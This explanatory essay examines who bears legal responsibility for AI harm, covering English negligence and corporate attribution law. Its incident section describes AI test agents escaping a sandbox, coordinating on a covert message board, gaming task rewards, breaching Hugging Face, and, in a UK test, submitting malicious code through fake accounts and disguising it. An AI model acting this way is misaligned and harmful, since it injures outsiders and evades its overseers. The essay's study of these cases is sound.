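# Who is responsible when an AI system causes harm: developer, deployer or the system itself

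## Who could be responsible, and what the law asks before it holds anyone liable

Liability for AI harm determines who must pay, or face punishment, when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures people, costs them money or misleads them. Most such systems are built around a model, a very large mathematical function whose behavior comes from training on data. Programmers write ordinary software rule by rule and can usually trace a fault to the line that caused it, but even the engineers who built a model often cannot explain why it produced one answer and not another. One company may train the model, a second may build a product around it and a third may run that product, so nobody in the chain may have intended the harm or known it was coming. Nobody can sue or prosecute the AI system itself, because the law does not treat it as a person.

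Responsibility means being open to blame for a harm. Liability, its legal counterpart, means being open to damages or punishment. The two usually coincide, but an employer may owe damages for a delivery driver's crash without having done anything blameworthy.

### The parties

Suppose a pharmacy chain pays an AI company for access to a model and uses it to run a chatbot on its website that answers questions about medicines. A father asks the chatbot how much fever syrup to give his daughter, the answer is far too high, and the girl falls ill. The AI company is the developer, the organization that trains a model or builds the AI system. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, the organization that puts the system to use. The father is the user, who gives the system its instructions, and his daughter, who never used the chatbot, is the victim. If the father had instead asked a chatbot app that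 the AI company runs itself, that company would be both developer and deployer, and the pharmacy chain would have no role.

AI supply chains can involve more companies than one developer and one deployer. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists seven steps, from collecting data to monitoring the finished system, and a different company may carry out each. A deployer may also do some of the developer's work. In the paper's example of a diagnostic system, the healthcare provider that will use it helps prepare the data for fine-tuning (further training for a particular job).

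An AI agent is a model with tools and a goal that takes many steps without anyone approving each one. When asked to arrange a holiday, for example, it picks the hotel and books the flights. It is not an agent in the legal sense, which means a person or company that has authority to act for another and whose acts can bind that other.

### Act, causation and fault

A court normally requires an act, causation and fault to hold anyone liable. An omission can count as the act if the defendant had a duty to act. Nobody at the pharmacy chain typed the wrong dose, so the relevant acts came earlier, when people trained the model, chose it, and offered it to parents with no check on the doses it gave.

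To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that it was a reasonably foreseeable result of that conduct. The defendant can respond that an independent event broke the chain of causation. AI systems complicate these arguments. If no one can tell why the chatbot gave that dose, the girl's lawyers will struggle to prove that better training would have prevented it. The Law Commission adds that they may need expensive experts to analyze a system whose inner details the developer protects as trade secrets. The developer might even argue that the chatbot's unpredicted answer broke the chain.

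Fault comes in two main forms. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care by someone who owes the victim a duty of care. It concerns conduct and requires no particular mental state. Other wrongs require a mental state of intention, knowledge or recklessness. Recklessness in English criminal law usually means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it.

Which form of fault matters depends largely on the type of case. In a civil case, the victim sues for damages and must prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state seeks punishment and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which for most offenses includes proving a mental state. But causing death by careless driving can be a crime even if the driver meant no harm, and some civil claims also require a mental state. A claim for deceit, for example, succeeds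 only against someone who intended a falsehood or was reckless about the truth.

Two doctrines let a claimant succeed without showing that the defendant was at fault. Vicarious liability, which American lawyers call respondeat superior, makes one party liable for another's wrong, typically an employer for an employee's. Strict liability does not depend on anyone's fault, so a manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product no matter how careful it was.

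### Why a company needs attribution rules

Developers and deployers are nearly always companies, and a company acts and thinks only through people. The law therefore needs attribution rules to determine whose acts and thoughts count as the company's own.

Attributing an employee's act to a company is rarely difficult. When a pharmacist hands over a box of tablets, the pharmacy chain has sold it. Attributing a mental state is harder. Suppose a tester at the chain saw its chatbot misstate doses and filed a report that nobody read, and the director who approved the launch never heard about the problem. The company knew about the errors if the tester's knowledge counts as the company's, but not if only the director's does. A conviction could depend on whose knowledge counts.

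AI systems also create a harder case, in which no person has a state of mind that could be attributed to the company. The Law Commission imagines a company that hands all its communications with investors to an AI system. The system learns that false statements about the company's products sell better, and starts making them. No employee reads the messages. English law makes it a crime to induce investment by knowingly or recklessly making false statements, but nobody knew that these statements were false. Recklessness would require someone to have been aware of the risk and to have taken it unreasonably, and the risk may have looked remote if the system had done well in testing. Even if the company "made" the statements, which a court might also have to decide, investors could have been deceived without anyone committing the offense.

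### Many hands

Philosophers had described two parts of this difficulty well before today's chatbots appeared. The older is the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm and it is unclear how to divide the responsibility among them. The name apparently goes back to a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson on the moral responsibility of public officials. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, by Lauwaert and Oimann, illustrates the problem with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had fallen asleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had given the captain no warning lights.

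On their reading, several people are responsible in the ferry case, and it is hard to work out what each must answer for and to what extent. The same applies fairly directly to AI supply chains, where flawed data, a rushed test and a careless launch may each have contributed to the same wrong answer.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes nobody may be responsible for a harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create such cases. In his account, blame requires control, so a person can justly be blamed only if she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by describing in the manual what the machine will do. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible because nobody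 expects a candle to do that.

A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither half of this scheme. Matthias imagines an office elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting and causing a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since delivery. The failure is not a defect in the usual sense either, because a system that learns by trial and error must sometimes err. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or face a growing class of cases where nobody had enough control to be blamed.

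Part of this argument applies only to machines that keep learning while in use, not to models that stay fixed after training. The rest applies to both. A neural network, the type of model behind today's chatbots, stores what it has learned in many numerical weights that nobody can simply read, so its makers have to infer what it will do by testing how it behaves.

The main reply is that responsibility should not require control at the moment of harm. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and hits a cyclist has no control over the car at that moment, but Lauwaert and Oimann still hold him responsible because he knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive. They argue that the owner of a self-driving car is in the same position. She cannot predict when or where an accident will happen, but she knows, or should know, what kinds of accident such a car can have, including hitting a cyclist.

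Matthias partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he grants that a learning elevator's behavior can be predicted statistically but dismisses the point because a statistic is no guarantee against error. The disagreement seems to be about what blame requires. Matthias thinks a person must have been able to foresee or avert the particular failure, while his critics think it is enough to have known the risk and gone ahead. Everyday practice supports the critics, since nobody would excuse the driver for not knowing exactly when his seizure would come. In another footnote, Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. His gap therefore covers the machine's particular act, but the decision to sell it can still be blamed.

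The reply also has limits. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap in responsibility may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable. They also name the user as the most obvious culprit, which fits a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon much better than a father who asks an AI system about fever syrup. The Law Commission points out that users may reasonably be unaware of a system's limitations, and a developer can miss a flaw in the training data even after full testing.

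English negligence law already treats foreseeability in much the same way. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers designed it to avoid people and tested it rigorously, and nobody can discover what went wrong, though perhaps it misclassified the child as rubbish. The makers will argue that no one could have foreseen this, but a court does not require the exact mechanism to be foreseeable, and even a very small risk can count. Here the foreseeable risk is that a robot moving around the same rooms as an infant might somehow hurt the infant.

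The makers may still win, because if they took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty and so were not negligent. Foreseeing the kind of harm therefore answers much of Matthias's worry, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when everyone was careful and the child was still hurt.

### How official bodies now state the difficulty

The Law Commission uses the term "liability gaps" for cases where no natural or legal person is liable for harm that an AI system causes. It expects them mostly with highly autonomous and adaptive systems, and thinks it hard to predict where they will appear. It does not assume that every gap needs filling, since plenty of harm between humans also leads to no liability. The commission would ask whether a given gap defeats the purposes of civil or criminal liability. Its paper contains no proposals for reform.

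The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has tried to say how English courts would decide civil claims over harm that nobody intended. It consulted on a draft early in 2026 and published the final statement on July 7, according to the law firm Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", however it is built. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the statement's three marks of autonomy: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over outputs. Each can make a claim harder to prove. Unpredictability makes it harder to show that the harm was foreseeable, opacity makes it harder to show what caused the harm, and limited control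 weakens the case that the user was at fault.

The Taskforce is nonetheless confident that existing law is adequate. In a statement that does not bind any court, it concludes that a developer or deployer, or both, would be "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI system, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by another legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

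The final text also partly addresses the problem of many hands. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, several parties may each breach a duty and contribute to a single harm, though no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. A court may then accept that a party "materially contributed" to the damage without applying the but-for test. Dividing the damages among the parties, often by percentages of fault, is a separate step. This approach still requires a breach of duty, so it would not help the infant injured by the robot whose makers had been careful.

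The effect of the Taskforce's conclusion depends on how broadly courts read the word "kind". If the pharmacy chatbot's failure counts as "a false answer", every developer could foresee it, since chatbots are known to invent things. If it counts as "a dangerous overdose of a children's syrup, after correct answers in every test", perhaps nobody could. The Law Commission recognises the danger of the broad description, because with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected", and a test that treats every harm as foreseeable cannot distinguish between defendants. Very few AI liability cases have reached the English courts, so it is still unclear how broadly judges will read "kind".

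## Four incidents on which the theories are tested

Because there are so few rulings, anyone testing a theory of company fault has to rely largely on incidents that no court has decided. Two of the four incidents date from the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked outsiders during security tests. In the third, a self-driving taxi dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street, and the company gave regulators an incomplete account. The fourth, a dispute over a few hundred dollars of airfare, is the only one in which a tribunal has ruled on liability.

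### OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. OpenAI had trained the models and was running the test on its own computers, so it was both developer and deployer. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept the agents off the internet.

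The agents needed a way to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal download service, which they used with a shared login. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the trouble to this service. On May 8 an agent in a training run could not open some online files that its task required, and it tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the service. On May 12 another agent left a note there asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service turned into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up. By May 26, agents had used the service to get onto the internet.

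OpenAI staff saw parts of this on three occasions before the breach. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI records no action in response.

The second occasion was June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the download service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before, and they kept using those rights until July 4, when their heavy traffic knocked the service offline.

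On July 5, responders investigating the outage found that agents had seriously compromised the service. They took it down that day, and OpenAI then rebuilt it, withdrew the shared login and blocked the flaw the agents had used. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but by OpenAI's account, the board and its significance were still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". OpenAI describes the responders and leaders only by function, so an outsider cannot tell how senior the leaders were or where the information stopped.

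Cybersecurity testing resumed on July 7. A few minutes after midnight, Coordinated Universal Time, agents were on the internet again.

Several earlier decisions by OpenAI had made this more likely. It ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its public products, to measure the models' full abilities. It let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' versions can, and an agent could be more likely to join the message board the longer it reasoned. OpenAI also had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had focused it on internal coding work and paid less attention to research tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

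The test contributed to the problem. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Training had also sometimes rewarded this kind of behavior. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for completing a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it earned the reward by exploiting a flaw in the setup to copy the original. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time but had no tool for setting one, so it took control of the machine to change the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI later found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach, an internal research model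 it never planned to release. The company learned much of this by reviewing old records, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI could have discovered than of what anyone there knew in June.

On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed, and it posted them for other agents to use. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes behind Hugging Face's datasets, took internal credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. They gained administrator-level control less than 13 hours after first getting access. The evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counted about 1,200 agents communicating on the message board and about 700 joining the attack.

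OpenAI says the agents committed the breach to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. In either case, they were pursuing the task OpenAI had set.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's systems prompted a wider investigation. A day later, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that two matched credentials from its breach. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21 and stopped all work on the main model on July 25.

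OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and calls the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The full combination may well have been rare, but several of its parts had appeared before. Agents had been looking for ways onto the internet since at least May 8, and on May 13 one used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential. OpenAI plans, among other changes, to clarify who can decide to pause or terminate activity when a model misbehaves.

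No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable for the breach, though California sued the company on November 16, 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned formal investigations of the same two companies.

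### Claude Mythos 5 and the UK AI Security Institute, 2026

In the British case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took action against real people and organizations between July 25 and 28, 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that assesses advanced models. Anthropic was the developer. AISI was the deployer because it ran the model, and also the user because it wrote the agents' instructions.

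The test used two simulated computer networks in which an agent had to complete a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

AISI's team did not know about the attacks until the morning of July 28, because nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. That morning, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network used to hide the origin of traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

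Both organizations had some earlier reason for concern. Anthropic had described two relevant tendencies in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's abilities and behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies them as motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI had considered the risk of giving agents internet access with earlier generations of models and judged it acceptable. OpenAI had also announced the Hugging Face breach on July 21, four days before the first of these actions. By then the general danger was known to be real, though none of this indicated that Mythos 5 would go after a particular software project.

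AISI decided to allow internet access so that agents could download tools and the test would resemble what a capable human attacker could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the access was deliberate and adds that it was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time. Both organizations were involved in reducing the safeguards. AISI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, which developers allow it to do as a trusted tester.

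AISI also did not instruct the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had assumed that a model with alignment training, meaning training to act as its makers intend, would not need telling. In some runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the instructions also mistakenly prohibited the network that an agent needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 attempted to attack the forbidden route in seven of the 10 runs where it received the faulty version. The mistake only partly explains the agents' behavior, since AISI found that some overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

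In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and looked for related software on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. It chose an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code, then used accounts for several invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the code was dangerous, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and kept trying. A human reviewer refused the code. Elsewhere, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents used the accounts and files it had left behind.

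AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert. The incident is therefore a weaker test of liability for damages than the Hugging Face breach, where the agents did get in. It is still a good test of fault, because a person who had done the same things might well have been prosecuted for the attempt.

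Of the two organizations, AISI was more specific about its own mistakes. It said it had not revisited its judgment on internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it accepted that it had no system designed to monitor the test live. It also acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behavior to some degree. In October, AISI (2026) set itself a demanding standard in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*: a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The July setup did not meet that standard, however well or badly Anthropic had trained the model.

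Anthropic named no failing of its own in its first public statement. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on August 4 that the company spoke of a need for "a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely. Anthropic was more forthcoming by the end of that month, when it discussed this incident together with three others, in which its models had entered real systems after an outside tester's environment was mistakenly left open to the internet. The company attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security as well as to the two tendencies in its models. It said its big effort to strengthen security that spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

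Anthropic also hypothesized that faults in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices, contributed to the incidents. During a month-long freeze that began in April, it had flagged more than 10% of these environments for problems such as being broken or allowing a model to cheat. It fixed those before using them again, but some faulty environments still got through, in some cases after human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks. In an experiment, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems more severely than Anthropic's public models did. This result makes the link plausible but does not show how much of Mythos 5's conduct in July came from flawed training.

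*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) is AISI's fullest analysis of the model's part in the incident. The researchers replayed the situation in simulation with seven models. Six of them, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but it clearly wasn't limited to one model or developer.

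In response, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, and was resuming most testing by October 1 (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices. Under these practices, tests have no internet access by default, and testers must state in the instructions what is off limits and check beforehand that the task can be solved. The developer is now asking deployers for precautions it had not previously secured.

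The legal consequences have been slight so far. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, and AISI informed the users the model had contacted. There is no known claim or prosecution against either organization over this test. The Federal Trade Commission has an inquiry into Anthropic, but it concerns safety incidents more generally.

### Cruise, 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, developed self-driving technology and ran its own taxi service with it, so it was both developer and deployer. On the night of October 2, 2023, one of its driverless cars hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. What Cruise's staff knew, and when, matters mainly for judging what the company later told the authorities.

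The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and General Motors and reported to their boards in January 2024. It found that more than 100 Cruise employees, including senior leaders and members of the legal, engineering and government affairs teams, knew about the dragging before the company met with officials on October 3. By contrast, OpenAI says its leaders in charge of incident response missed the significance of what others had seen.

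Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting some early news coverage, which suggested that the taxi had caused the accident. A human driver had struck the woman first, throwing her into the taxi's path, and had then fled. Cruise's public statement explained this and said that the taxi had then "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". It left out the dragging, and the company kept giving journalists this incomplete account after its staff knew the taxi had dragged her.

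In the meetings with regulators, employees played or tried to play a video of the whole event, but they didn't point out the dragging because they planned to let the video show it. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's leaders or employees had set out to deceive the regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, among other things. Cruise had commissioned the investigation, so the findings on intent deserve some caution, although the firm was quite critical of Cruise.

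Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some kinds of crash so that they would not block the road, which makes sense after many collisions. The taxi braked, hit the woman and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath, so the car pulled toward the side of the road, reaching a little under 8 miles per hour before it stopped again. A human driver who knew he had just hit someone would almost certainly have stayed where he was.

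California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned the following month, and the company dismissed nine executives in December. The injured woman settled with Cruise for a reported $8 million to $12 million. In 2024 the federal road safety regulator imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on Cruise for incomplete crash reports.

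The criminal case ended in November 2024 with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but agree to drop it if the company keeps to certain terms. Cruise admitted that it had submitted a written account of the crash that falsely omitted the dragging, in order to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and cooperate with the authorities for three years. The crime was what people at Cruise reported after the crash, and the company faced no criminal charge for how its software had driven. Because the case never went to trial, no court had to decide whose intention counted as the company's.

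### Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the discounts some airlines give people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and claim the discount within 90 days. This was wrong, because Air Canada did not give the discount after travel. The correct policy was on another page of the website, which the chatbot's answer linked to.

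Nothing in the tribunal's decision suggests that anyone at Air Canada knew about the error before Moffatt complained. The airline as a whole knew the correct rule, since it had published it. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it. Air Canada still refused the refund and offered Moffatt a $200 coupon. He declined it and took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims.

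Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". That idea is Rivers's summary of where the argument led, though later commentary often presents it as the airline's own words. He rejected the idea, finding that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that it made no difference whether the information came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

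In February 2024 Rivers held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses out by doing so. Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. The airline had also objected that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, but Rivers replied that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to 812.02 with interest and fees.

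The ruling was based on negligence, so Moffatt did not have to prove that anyone at Air Canada knew the chatbot was wrong. It is a weaker guide to AI liability than its fame suggests. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not need to decide whether it learned from data or followed a script. The decision does not name the company that built the chatbot, so the question of a developer's share of the liability never arose. A small-claims decision of this kind also does not bind other courts.

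| Incident | Developer | Deployer | Who had warning | Legal outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | An internal team in late May; on-call staff on June 27; incident responders on July 5 | California's lawsuit pending; federal subpoenas; European investigation reportedly planned |
| Mythos 5 test, 2026 | Anthropic | AISI | Anthropic knew of similar tendencies in its models; AISI knew internet access carried a risk and had judged it acceptable | No known claim or prosecution over the test; federal subpoena to Anthropic over safety incidents |
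| Cruise, 2023 | Cruise | Cruise | No established warning of the dragging; more than 100 employees knew of it before the meetings with regulators | Permits suspended; settlement with the victim; $1.5 million civil penalty; $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 | Not named in the decision | Air Canada | No known warning of the error; the correct rule was on the airline's website | Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation; 812.02 Canadian dollars including interest and fees |

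## Identification: the company is guilty only if a senior person is

English criminal courts have usually applied a theory called identification, under which a company intends, knows or is reckless about something only if a sufficiently senior person in it does. Prosecutors must prove every element of the offense against that person, whether or not they put him on trial. If they succeed, the company is guilty too, without further proof.

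The argument for identification starts from the principle that criminal courts do not punish one person for another's misdeeds. As Lord Morris, one of the judges in the leading case, said, "In general, criminal liability only results from personal fault." In *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2025), Jeremy Horder, a criminal law scholar, calls identification a moral argument "by proxy". Unlike its directors, a company has no conscience, but if it is guilty only when they are, it gets the same protection against undeserved punishment that they have.

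According to Horder, a director's fault should count and a junior's should not because directors answer to nobody above them inside the company. Suppose the pharmacy chain's board bans kickbacks and reminds every manager of the ban, but a regional manager pays one to win a hospital contract. A civil court might well make the chain pay for his wrong. Convicting the chain of corruption is harder to justify, because the people who run it had forbidden exactly what he did. Lawyers call this a problem of fair labeling, the principle that a conviction should accurately describe what the convicted party did.

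### From a ship's boilers to a supermarket shelf

The rule began in a civil case, Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum (1915), about a cargo of benzine that burned aboard a ship with defective boilers. As Ma and Ryder recount in *Progress or stagnation?* (2025), the managing director, Lennard, knew about the boilers and did nothing. A shipowner could escape liability by showing that the loss had happened without its "actual fault or privity", so the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whether Lennard's fault was also the fault of the company that owned the ship. Viscount Haldane held that it was, because Lennard was the company's "directing mind and will". Judges extended the idea to criminal law in the 1940s.

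The leading criminal case began in September 1969, when a Tesco supermarket in Northwich, in the north of England, advertised Radiant washing powder in its window for 2 shillings and 11 pence, a shilling off. One evening, an assistant found no reduced packets left and filled the shelf with full-price ones. She did not tell the store manager, Mr. Clement, who wrote "all special offers O.K." in his records without checking that shelf. The next day, a pensioner looking for the cheaper packet had to pay full price and complained, and magistrates fined Tesco £25.

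The offense required no mental state, but Tesco could avoid conviction by proving that another person was at fault and that it had taken all reasonable precautions and "exercised all due diligence". It had sent Clement on courses, issued him a manual and had an inspector visit the store every week. Clement had been careless, so the outcome depended on whether his carelessness counted as Tesco's. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords decided that it did not, and Tesco won its appeal.

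Lord Reid explained that a person whose mind is the company's mind "is acting as the company", not as its representative. Normally such people are the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers. Their subordinates do not act as the company, because they carry out orders from above, even if they have some discretion. Clement ran one of several hundred stores, under a branch inspector, an area controller, a regional director and the board. Lord Reid allowed one extension. A board may delegate part of its management functions to someone with full discretion to act independently, and that person then acts as the company within the limits of the delegation.

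*Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995) loosened the rule. Two investment managers at Meridian, a Hong Kong company, used its money to buy shares as part of a scheme to take over a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required anyone with a substantial shareholding to disclose it as soon as they knew they had one. Meridian's board did not know about the shareholding, but its chief investment officer did. The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard final appeals from New Zealand, held that his knowledge was enough to put Meridian in breach of the law. If only the board's knowledge had counted, a company could have delayed disclosure by not telling its directors.

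Lord Hoffmann reasoned in that case that no single person is the company's mind for every purpose, so a court should read the particular statute and work out whose knowledge "was for this purpose intended to count". Parliament can also specify this in the statute. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022) gives the example of a 2015 law on specialist printing equipment, under which a company counts as knowing a fact about a supply if the person responsible for that supply knows it.

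Under this approach, if a statute required companies to report dangerous behavior by their AI models promptly, a court might well decide that the on-call engineer's knowledge counted as the company's. But when nothing in a statute suggests a special rule, English courts still look for the directing mind.

### Large companies and the senior-manager test

One objection is that this rule favors large companies. In a firm with one director, the directing mind makes nearly every decision, while in a chain like Tesco the people who deal with customers are several ranks below anyone whose guilt counts as the company's. The prosecution in Tesco argued that "the more remote the owner, the less likely is he to be convicted". Hansard (1971), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that weeks after the ruling a member complained that nobody had expected a large company to escape by blaming one of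 its managers. The minister replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the law.

The best evidence for the objection came later, from the Barclays case. The bank raised billions of pounds in 2008, mostly from Qatari investors, and the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud, alleged that the bank had disguised £322 million in extra commissions as payments for advice. The chief executive, John Varley, was directly involved in negotiating the advisory agreements. But according to Ma and Ryder, the court ruled that he was not the bank's directing mind for this purpose, because the board and its committees reviewed and approved the decisions. The charges against both the bank and Varley failed. Ma and Ryder worry that such rulings give boards a reason not to supervise executives closely.

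Defenders of the rule reply that it ties the company's guilt to a human being who could have chosen otherwise, and was never meant to produce equal conviction rates. If prosecutors cannot find such a person in a large company, they argue, perhaps nobody senior did anything criminal. In *Corporate crime and the senior manager test*, Tom McNeill stresses the importance of evidence and criticizes the notion that large companies were "getting away with it" merely because investigators lacked evidence against their directors.

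This reply is a good defense of requiring a guilty person, but a weaker defense of requiring that person to sit on the board. A regional manager who pays a bribe could also have chosen otherwise. The case for not treating his guilt as the company's has to rest on fair labeling, and it weakens as managers gain more freedom to run large parts of the business.

Parliament eventually lowered the rank a guilty person must hold for the company to be guilty too. From December 26, 2023, a company was guilty of fraud and certain other economic crimes if one of its senior managers committed them. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended this to every offense from June 29, 2026. A senior manager is an individual who "plays a significant role" in deciding how "the whole or a substantial part" of the organization's activities are to be managed or organized, or in actually managing or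 organizing them. The manager must have been acting within the actual or apparent scope of his authority, but the company need not have authorized the crime. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) gives the example of a finance chief who lies about the company's accounts, since making statements about the accounts is part of the job.

It is hard to say who counts as a senior manager, because job titles do not decide it. The Law Commission thought the definition would usually leave out the manager of a single store, so Clement would probably still not count. It also thought that if a media company published two newspapers, the senior management of each would be covered. Horder asks what would happen if the company owned a string of local papers, each with an editor doing much the same job. He also suggests that the definition could include someone who runs a company's IT and mostly follows rules that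 others set. On that reading, the head of security or research infrastructure at an AI developer could well be a senior manager, but an engineer on the night shift could not.

Section 250 gives a careful company no defense. In the kickback example, the chain would be guilty even if its board proved that it had done everything reasonable to stop bribery, as long as the regional manager ran a substantial part of the business. A company can even be liable when it was the victim of its manager's crime, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). Horder thinks this gives companies a perverse reason to cover up for their managers. McNeill thinks the rule is in effect simple vicarious liability, though he doubts that a defense would often succeed when a senior manager was the wrongdoer.

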